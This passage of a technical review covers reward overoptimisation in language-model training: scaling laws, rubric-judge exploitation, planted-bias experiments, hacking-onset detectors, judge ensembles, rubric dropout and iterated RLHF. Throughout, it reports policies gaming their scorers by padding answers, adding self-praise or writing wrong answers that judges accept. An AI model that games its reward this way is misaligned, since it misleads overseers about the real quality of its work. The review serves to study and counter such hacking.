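Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning is less certain because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, which cannot be right, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

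Individual questions do not follow these curves. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy's top choice from 10 candidates was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice from 100 was an answer about a tornado (−0.34), and from 30,000 it was one about a pothole (0.55). Researchers therefore need to average over many questions to find a peak. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scored the pothole answer higher than the sponge.

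### What moves the peak

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, which declined less with further optimisation. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 didn't.

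The gold scores of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, although the larger policy gained less from optimisation. A KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not improve it at any given divergence, so the penalty worked like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the KL penalty may depend on their training settings.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a simple rule for the effect of data, which the earlier work did not find. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and selection from up to 8,192 candidates.

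Their theoretical model explains why growth is so slow. If gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise this limit. Ten times as many comparisons increase the useful divergence by at most about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means at most ten times as many candidates.

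The experiments clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or to its square root. They distinguish less clearly between the square root of log M and log M, which explain 99.2% and 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or with policy training.

Optimising an imperfect proxy can make the true score rise and then fall. The true score can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, according to an analysis that *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions got worse almost immediately. Between updates 15 and 45, its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% while the proxy score rose. The KL divergence stayed below 0.01 nats, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers. A divergence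 that was safe in one experiment may therefore be far too large in another.

### Forecasting from human ratings

People can provide the reference instead of a gold model, but rating enough answers at every stage of training is expensive. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate the beginning of the curve from ratings that people give before any optimisation. Their formula is

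gain = A × √KL + B × KL

This has the same form as Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-n, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. With a correlation of 0.5, the first term predicts a gain of 0.22 standard deviations at 0.10 nats. B corrects for how the gain changes as selection concentrates on high-scoring answers.

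Choi and colleagues tested the forecast only up to 0.10 nats, about half the divergence produced by picking the better of two answers. When they trained a model, the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would give at the same divergence. A negative B means the gain is starting to slow, but does not show where the gain will peak. Developers can therefore use the forecast to help decide whether a proxy is worth optimising, but not when to stop.

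### A training judge and a reference panel

Developers now often score answers to open-ended questions with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. For example, a medical rubric might require an answer to list at least three symptoms. A language model judges which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on rubric-based rewards, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in separate runs. A panel of three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) provided the reference score and had no influence on training.

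Every 25 updates, they looked for criteria that the training judge now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. Their exploitation rate is

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If all three panel models reject the first, disagree about the second and accept the third, the rate is 5/10, or 50%. The disputed criterion counts as correctly credited, so Mahmoud and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound.

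| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | Weak | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge in medicine, the rate rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters alike.

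A judge that makes random mistakes will wrongly credit some criteria at every check, so a rise in wrongly credited criteria is better evidence of exploitation than their level. In problems with known answers, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) corrects for this by measuring only the increase, since the start of training, in wrong answers that the judge accepts.

A rise can also mislead, because the rate can go up without any increase in wrong credits. If the judge wrongly credits 40 new criteria at every check while the number it credits correctly falls from 60 to 20, the rate climbs from 40% to 67%. The rate therefore needs to be read alongside the reference score. In medicine with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by update 250 and then fell to 0.36 by update 450, while the training judge's score kept rising.

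HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations, showed a similar pattern. When trained against the weak judge, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at update 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. (Mahmoud and colleagues report a quarter, but the scores in their table work out to a fifth.) When trained against the strong judge, the model reached 0.319 at update 350 and stayed close to that. Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, but GPT-4.1 did the grading here. It and both training judges come from OpenAI, so the check is only partly independent.

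### The same mistakes, in different numbers

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups:

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, the answer might mention two conditions without making the required distinction between them.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or did not support, such as a recommendation without the required reason.
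- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges and changed little during training. Language models described and classified the cases, so some of this similarity may come from the classifier. If the pattern is real, developers could reduce the first kind of mistake by splitting compound criteria into separate ones.

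### A stopping signal without a panel

Running three large models on every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. The policy first writes answers with the rubric in its instructions. The researchers then calculate how probable those same answers are with and without the rubric:

gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)] / number of tokens

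The gap is normally negative because answers generated with the rubric are more probable with it than without it. If the average log-probability per token is −1.2 without the rubric and −0.8 with it, the gap is −0.4. A gap closer to zero means the policy has learned to write without the rubric much as it would with it.

This is useful because the answers written with the rubric stayed good throughout training. In medicine with the weak judge, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83, about twice the highest score for the policy's ordinary answers. Across the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score ranged from 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 updates of each other.

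For the three policy sizes in medicine, stopping when the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the panel's score, while stopping at the training judge's peak lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. The signal works, but stopping late did little harm by the panel's measure. The gap also cannot detect faults in the rubric, since it measures how closely the policy follows that rubric.

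### When a better rubric score means a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues also had the three panel models compare the original model's answers with those of the model trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not.

| Quality, on a scale of 1 to 7 | Original model | Trained model |
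|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewards an answer for containing something, and less than 9% rewards it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A longer answer has more chances to include what the rubrics reward. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and also contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that these are correlations, and that they have not tested the explanation by training a model on better-balanced rubrics.

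Even in the comparison without rubrics, the judges had instructions to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. Those standards are sensible for medical advice, but they favour the original model's style. Human preferences between these answers would be stronger evidence.

The choice of reference can therefore determine whether a run seems to have done harm. The strong-judge run in medicine kept improving on its rubrics almost to the end, but its final model was worse in overall quality than the one it started from.

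### Planting a bias to time the onset

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when a policy begins to exploit its judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created a test environment called CHERRL in which they plant the bias themselves. One judge scores the answer normally, and a second adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen feature:

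proxy score = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The features were particular words, friendly phrases or blessings, self-praise, and a fixed format. The researchers planted each one separately in two tasks, instruction following and medical conversation, and trained a 4-billion-parameter policy.

They date the onset to the first update at which the average gap between proxy and clean score reaches a threshold and the feature appears in a minimum share of the highest-scoring answers. A gap of 0.10, for example, means that one answer in five receives the bonus. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and used the most common result.

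| Planted feature | Task | Onset (update) | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly phrases | Medical | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Particular words | Medical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Fixed format | Instructions | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

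The odds ratio for the first 60 updates is the odds that a good answer contains the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer does. Features with a ratio below 1 are more common in poor answers. They took longer to spread, probably because training for good answers also discouraged them. This pattern is plausible but not established, since there were only six runs.

Exploitation that began late could still do considerable damage. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. The policy took 460 updates to begin exploiting that bonus, yet the result was the worst for any feature in the medical task.

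The other two combinations, friendly phrases in instruction following and a fixed format in medical conversation, produced no hacking. The features may have been too rare for the policy to discover. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a judge was built to accept any answer that lacked the required box, but the policy wrote only 5 such answers in 76,800 samples and did not exploit the flaw. A training run without hacking may therefore mean only that the policy has not yet found the flaw.

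Most developers have no clean score to compare with, so Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for the onset of hacking using only prompts, rubrics, answers and proxy scores from the training log. It compares early and late answers, guesses what has changed, and then narrows down when the change began. Its best version was off by an average of 20 updates. Two simpler monitors, which judged 16 evenly spaced checkpoints separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison does not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

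### What a model can show as a reference

Tracking the scores of two judges reveals changes that neither score shows alone. If one judge always scores answers 5 points too high, the gap between their scores stays the same. A widening gap suggests that the policy has changed in a way that one judge rewards more than the other. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, the reference score peaked near update 240 while the proxy score kept rising. The gap alone does not show which judge is wrong.

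Mahmoud and colleagues compared all their judges with the verdicts of medical and science experts on more than 6,000 criteria. On macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to accuracy on passes and on failures, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did. Some of the 15–28% of its new credits that the panel rejected may therefore have been correct. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, which supports treating the panel as the better guide in the runs trained with the weak judge.

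Adding more models to a panel helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The effective number of independent votes is

votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

where k is the number of judges. Nine judges were thus worth about 2.2 independent ones, and three with the same correlation would be worth about 1.7. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas truly independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The correlation may be different for rubric criteria, but unanimity is clearly weaker evidence than it looks.

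Training can also exploit mistakes that judges share. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a study in which policies learned to write wrong answers that their own judge accepted, as did judges from other families. In another study it describes, policies scored well with a gold judge partly by writing text that fooled it. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that when judges share a doubt, the trained model learns to refuse, and that a jury of judges does not prevent this.

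If the policy gains from an error that both judges make, the reference score can keep rising after answer quality has started to fall, so the harm shows up later than it begins. The peak of a model-based reference score is therefore better treated as the latest sensible stopping point than as a safe target. Expert labels on answers from late in training would help to check that peak. Mahmoud and colleagues' expert labels were for answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not trained against either judge.

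## Limiting how hard the score is optimised

Developers who cannot make a scorer more accurate can still optimise less strongly against it. They can draw fewer candidates, choose among them less greedily, combine several scorers, vary the score during training or stop early. Each of these limits also prevents some improvement on questions where the scorer is right, so its value depends on how wrong the scorer is and how much harm a wrong answer does.

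### Fewer candidates

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues used a learned verifier to rank solutions to mathematical word problems, and accuracy fell once they sampled more than a few hundred solutions per problem. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that beam search exploited errors in a process reward model on easy problems, presumably because the language model's first attempts at these are often right, which leaves little for search to improve.

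With a verifier that only accepts or rejects answers, the number of candidates matters in a different way. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that draws N answers and returns a random one from those the verifier accepts. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, τ the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong ones it accepts. The verifier then accepts any given answer with probability s = τp + f(1 − p), and the system returns a right answer with probability

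(τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Drawing more answers brings the second factor close to 1 but cannot raise the first, which is the share of accepted answers that are right.

Suppose the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Half the problems are easy, and the model gets them right 60% of the time. The other half are hard, and it gets them right 2% of the time. A right answer is worth 1 and no answer is worth 0.

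| Candidates | Right answers | Wrong answers | Net value if a wrong answer costs 1 | Net value if it costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 3% | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 43% | 6% | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 51% | 10% | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 56% | 20% | 0.36 | −0.23 |
| 100 | 63% | 37% | 0.26 | −0.85 |

Four candidates are enough for nearly all the easy problems. Further sampling mostly affects the hard ones, where 71% of the answers the verifier accepts are wrong.

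*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this pattern in programming. Language models wrote at least 200 programs for each task in the HumanEval benchmark. The benchmark's own tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests showed which accepted programs were correct. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program returned them but converted decimals to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

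When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. With a high enough penalty, it was zero. A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of tries. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests, and for some model families the share of wrong programs rose slowly enough to justify many more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why these families differed.

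The same problem affects training data, because developers often train on solutions that a verifier has accepted, and for hard problems they keep sampling solutions until one passes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) grouped problems by how many samples this took and had human experts recheck the accepted solutions. The share of wrong solutions rose with the number of samples, and language-model judges underestimated it.

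### Choosing less greedily

A scorer that ranks answers can do more damage than one that only accepts or rejects them, because a new candidate can displace a right answer that was in the lead. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, derived a limit on how far best-of-n falls short of an ideal policy. For scores between 0 and 1 and a large enough n, the shortfall is at most a constant times

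C × log(1/ε) / n + ε√n

ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary answers. C measures how rare good answers are, and is about 50 if the model writes them one time in 50. The first term falls as n grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the candidates. The second rises because a larger set is more likely to contain an answer that the scorer badly overrates, as with the rare bug described earlier. Because such errors are rare, they hardly affect ε. For example, a scorer that overrates one answer in 100 by 0.5 and is exact on the rest has an ε of only 0.05.

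Huang and colleagues proved that the loss grows in proportion to ε√n in some cases. The best n rises slowly as the scorer improves. Halving the error allows about 1.6 times as many candidates.

Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, has a separate setting for caution, so that n only determines how much computing to spend. It gives each answer the weight

weight = max(0, (score − λ) / β)

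where β sets the caution and the algorithm picks λ so that the weights average 1. It then returns an answer at random, with a probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose 90% of a model's answers score 0.5, 9% score 0.8, and 1% score 1.0 only because the scorer overrates them. With β = 0.02, λ is 0.62 and the weights for the three groups are 0, 9 and 19. The method returns an answer that scores 0.8 81% of the time and an overrated one 19% of the time, however many candidates it draws. Picking the highest-scoring of 100 answers would return an overrated one 63% of the time, and picking from 1,000 would almost always return one.

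A KL penalty restrains the choice less, because it weights each answer in proportion to exp(score/β). With the same β, overrated answers would make up more than 99.9% of the output. Raising β to 0.1 would lower their share to 35%, but 21% of the output would then be answers that scored only 0.5.

The cautious method does worse than best-of-n when the scorer is right. If the answers scoring 1.0 were really the best, best-of-n would find them, but the cautious method would return them only 19% of the time. The experiments by Huang and colleagues are consistent with this. The table shows the change in accuracy when choosing from up to 8,192 candidates, relative to a single answer from the small model Phi-3-Mini.

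| Reward model | Grade-school problems, best-of-n | Grade-school problems, pessimistic | Competition problems, best-of-n | Competition problems, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| Llama, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

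Pessimism clearly improved results with the smallest reward model on grade-school problems. Most of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues used the best β in each case but did not tune n. Under their theory, a well-chosen n is nearly optimal when answers are either right or wrong, as they were here.

Several other methods also make the choice less greedy:

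- *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of individual unfamiliar answers whose reward is uncertain. On grade-school problems, accuracy kept rising with n, while plain best-of-n rose and then fell.
- *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which more optimisation must eventually do harm, and introduces a procedure called HedgeTune for finding the best setting.
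- Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse a soft version of best-of-n that favours high scores without always taking the highest.

The theory of best-of-n is not settled. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) re-examines, under different assumptions, whether the method is as weak as earlier work suggested.

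### A second scorer for the estimate

Even when the search is limited, the value of the chosen answer still has to be estimated. In the earlier example with 100 candidates and equal unit errors, the winner's score averages 3.55, but its true value averages only 1.77. A second scorer with independent errors does not tend to overrate that answer, so its score for the winner also averages 1.77. Double Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, applies the same idea to an agent's actions, using one estimate to pick the action and another to evaluate it.

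Shared errors weaken this check. If the two scorers' errors have a correlation of ρ, the second scorer repeats on average a share ρ of the winner's error:

second score = 1.77 + ρ × 1.77

If the two scorers' errors had a correlation of 0.39, the value Kohli measured among nine language-model judges, the second score would average 2.47. At a correlation of 0.8, it would average 3.19. If the errors were identical, it would average 3.55, and the second scorer would add no information.

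The second scorer could instead help choose the answer. Picking the answer with the highest average of two independent scores raises the winner's true value from 1.77 to 2.05. But the winner's average score is 3.07, which is too high, and no independent score is left to correct it.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how independent a second scorer is. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. These were almost equally accurate on held-out data. But when one of them picked the best of n answers, reward models from other pretraining runs scored its choices significantly lower than reward models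 from the same run did. This also happened with the larger models.

This affects the Anthropic set-up described earlier, which trains a separate scorer on each half of the preference data. Both scorers started from models with the same pretraining data, so Eisenstein and colleagues think comparing them may understate reward hacking.

Scorers from different model families may be more independent, but they can also disagree about what a good answer is. Afrin and Shihab (2026) compared two such models as references in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where nobody could check which model was right.

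### Taking the mean or the lowest score

An ensemble combines the scores from several scorers to choose an answer. Suppose three scorers give one answer 2, 2 and 2, and another 5, 1 and 1.5. Choosing by the mean selects the second answer, at 2.5, because of one very high score. Choosing by the minimum selects the first. A third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which penalises disagreement between scorers. With a multiplier of 0.5, the second answer drops to about 0.9, below the first answer's 2.

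Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested all three rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using five small reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the reference. They also ran a version in which a quarter of the training labels were wrong, to imitate disagreement among human labellers. With up to 12,500 candidates, the minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation. The mean overoptimised when the labels were noisy, though it still beat a single scorer. Ensembles improved the final reference score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

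In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it entirely. With a single scorer, Coste and colleagues needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably limited the gain in the reference score.

Eisenstein and colleagues, who used real human preferences, were less optimistic and found that taking the minimum score worked worse than the other rules. Ensembles from different pretraining runs worked better than those that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single reward models. But policies still learned some habits that every ensemble member overrated. Summaries became too short when the policy was trained for factual accuracy and too long when it was trained for general quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats.

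The kind of labelling error may explain part of the difference. Coste and colleagues added random mistakes, which do not consistently reward any particular habit. But if people tend to prefer a certain format, every scorer trained on their choices can learn to reward it, regardless of random seed.

Training on comparisons leaves the zero point of each scorer's scale arbitrary, so a scorer with a low zero point could supply the minimum every time. To prevent this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

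Correlated errors limit the gain from even a large ensemble. If each scorer has an error variance of 1, the error variance of their mean is 1 divided by the effective number of votes, defined earlier. Adding scorers cannot reduce this variance below the correlation between their errors. The table applies this to the best of 100 candidates, using Kohli's correlation as an illustration.

| Scorers averaged | Value of the winner, independent errors | Value of the winner, correlation of 0.39 |
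|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.93 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 2.04 |
| Unlimited | 2.51 | 2.13 |

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for policy training. As the ensemble grows, the policy approaches the best possible one if the scorers are unbiased, but if they share a bias, it approaches the policy that fits that bias.

Disagreement between scorers cannot reveal a bias they all share. If every judge adds a point for a confident tone, their scores are the same as if a confident tone really made answers a point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the judges' scores alone can distinguish these cases, so penalising disagreement does not correct the shared error.

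They also compared six ways of choosing among 32 solutions to grade-school problems from a very small model. The mean of five judges picked a right answer for 10% of the problems, and none of the other rules differed reliably from it. At least one of the 32 solutions was right for about 37% of the problems, so every rule missed most of the problems it could have got right. Averaging five judges beat using one by about 3 percentage points, and it reduced how much the chosen solution's score overstated its quality.

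A larger panel may not beat its best member. In Kohli's tests, a vote of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time on one dataset, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two others, the best judge was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Weighted voting and similar methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost through correlation. Finding the best judge requires trusted labels, so a panel is still reasonable for someone who has none.

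### Changing the rubric at every update

A rubric usually includes some general criteria, such as that an answer should be well organised. A policy can satisfy these with the same template every time, and a fixed rubric rewards the template at every update. *Rubric Dropout*, by Yang and colleagues at Scale AI, removes a random share of the criteria at each update, keeps at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. Within an update, all answers to a question are scored on the same criteria, because GRPO compares them with each other. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra grading.

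Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 updates, the more expensive Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided a reference score on separate benchmarks. The largest effect was in science with the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Criteria dropped | Highest reference score | Fall from the peak by update 600 | Average over updates 400–600 |
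|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 21.5 points | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 69.4 | 18.0 points | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 69.8 | 16.4 points | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it, probably because it leaves the average reward for using a template unchanged. Suppose a template satisfies one of ten equal criteria, which is worth 0.1. If dropout removes half the criteria at random, that criterion counts only half the time, but it is then one of five and worth 0.2, so the average reward is still 0.1. Dropout does make the reward less steady, which may slow learning.

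In medicine, the gains for the same model were small. The average late score was 28.2 without dropout, 29.2 with 30% and 30.1 with 50%. Dropping 60% lowered it to 27.7, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that matters. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best distinguish a policy's answers, scored 27.0. It may have given more weight to the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

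Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria express the same requirement, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole, which raises the chance of removing all three to 50%. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in the reported comparisons.

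Most of these results come from single training runs, so the small differences could be chance. In the one exception, Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with independent dropout at 50%, and its late scores were 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The reported 3-point gain from dropout uses the better run, while the reported 2.8-point gain from Block Dropout uses the worse one as its baseline. If the earlier run of each kind is compared instead, Block Dropout is 1.1 points behind. The science gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest model are more convincing.

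### Early stopping and KL penalties

A developer who can stop training when the reference score peaks may not need dropout. In the medical runs with the largest model, the best reference score was 31.2 without dropout and between 30.6 and 31.5 with it. Stopping early also saves computing. It requires reference scores, but only for saved versions of the model on a fixed set of prompts. In the dropout experiments, the reference judge cost about 20 times as much per word as the training judge, which made it too expensive to grade every training answer but affordable to use every 20 updates.

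When the best of 30 saved versions is chosen by reference score, its score will be slightly too high because the scores are noisy. Scoring the chosen version again on new prompts removes most of that bias, for the same reason that a second scorer does.

A KL penalty needs no reference score during training, which makes it useful between checks. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues it worked much like early stopping, so it is better seen as a way to slow optimisation than as a way to reach a higher maximum reference score. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that it does not correct the scorer's errors. Staying near the starting point is safe only if the scorer is accurate there, which is doubtful if the scorer learned from another model's answers. The penalty also discourages good changes as much as bad ones.

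Coste and colleagues' results suggest combining a light penalty with a cautious ensemble if running several scorers is practical. With only one scorer, a light penalty and regular checks against a reference are probably better than a penalty strong enough to prevent all overoptimisation.

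## Updating the scorer as the learner improves

A fixed scorer that is accurate when training begins can become inaccurate as the policy changes. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured this by pairing right and wrong solutions from the current policy and counting how often a process reward model (PRM) gave the right one the higher score. A fixed PRM was highly accurate at first but became less accurate as the policy trained. PRMs that continued training on the policy's new solutions became more accurate over the same period.

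### How a fixed scorer ages

A policy can learn to exploit the scorer or begin to write kinds of answers that the scorer has no criteria for. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds a third problem, that scores can bunch near the top of the scale. Suppose a judge's scores for answers to a question ranged from 4 to 9 out of 10 early on, but now range from 9 to 9.2. GRPO rescales scores within each group, so it then magnifies differences that may be mostly noise.

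Every five updates, Li and colleagues have a language model inspect recent answers and their scores, then propose changes to the reward system. It can change the criteria, the scoring method or the way scores are combined. For example, an answer with made-up statistics may keep a high score even after the judge gets a new criterion about evidence. A separate penalty would lower it. The method scores the same recent answers with the current and proposed systems, and adopts a change only if it fixes the fault and leaves the scores of unaffected answers largely unchanged.

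On writing and role-play benchmarks, all three judges rated this method above four others. But language models both chose the changes and judged the results, so a mistake they all make could remain uncorrected after every revision.

Video generators have a similar problem. In *CoRe* (2026), the gap between a fixed reward model's scores for real and generated videos grew as training went on. The gap stayed near zero when the reward model was updated five to ten times for each generator update. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because a reward model that cannot tell good videos from bad ones would also produce a small gap.

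### Fresh labels between rounds

In iterated RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers train a policy, collect new comparisons of its answers, retrain the reward model and train the policy again. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied what to carry over from one round to the next. They ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter gold model replaced the human labellers, and each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions.

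| What to carry over | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All rounds, the newest round, or a sample of fixed size | Using all rounds worked best |
| Reward models | The newest one, or a combination of all of them | Combining helped little with the smaller reward models and more with the larger ones |
| Policy | Restart from the original model, continue from the last one, or start in between | Restarting was the most robust |

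In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the original model. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances, whichever comparisons the reward model had trained on. This held even for the reward model trained on only the newest comparisons, which had no more data than in the first round, so fresher data must have helped. The reward model trained on all the comparisons had four times as much data by the end, and some of its advantage probably comes from quantity.

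Continuing from the last policy was risky. When such a policy overoptimised in the second round, its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth, even though the reward model had improved. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's outputs becoming less varied, which leaves the algorithm little to choose between. Starting from a point between the old and new policies gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover. Restarting avoids the problem but discards what the policy has learned.

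The gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In each round, the proxy and gold scores diverged again once the policy moved beyond the answers in the new comparisons. The experiment also favours fresh labels because the gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, so any harm from biased labels would not appear in the results.

### Continuous updates from checked answers

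Collecting human labels for every update would be far too slow. The method that Cui and colleagues developed, PRIME, instead uses a program that checks final answers. Its PRM is itself a language model, and the score of each token comes from comparing it with a fixed reference model:

token score = β × log [ p_PRM(token) / p_reference(token) ]

With β = 0.05, a token that is twice as likely under the PRM as under the reference model scores about 0.035. Because log probabilities add, the token scores sum to a score for the whole solution. Training raises this sum for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others, so the PRM learns to score every token using only labels for final answers.

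At each update, the policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems and a program checks them. The PRM trains on the results, and the policy trains on both the token scores and the checked answers. Cui and colleagues compared three PRMs:

- a PRM trained beforehand on 500,000 extra solutions and then left fixed
- the same PRM with continuous updates
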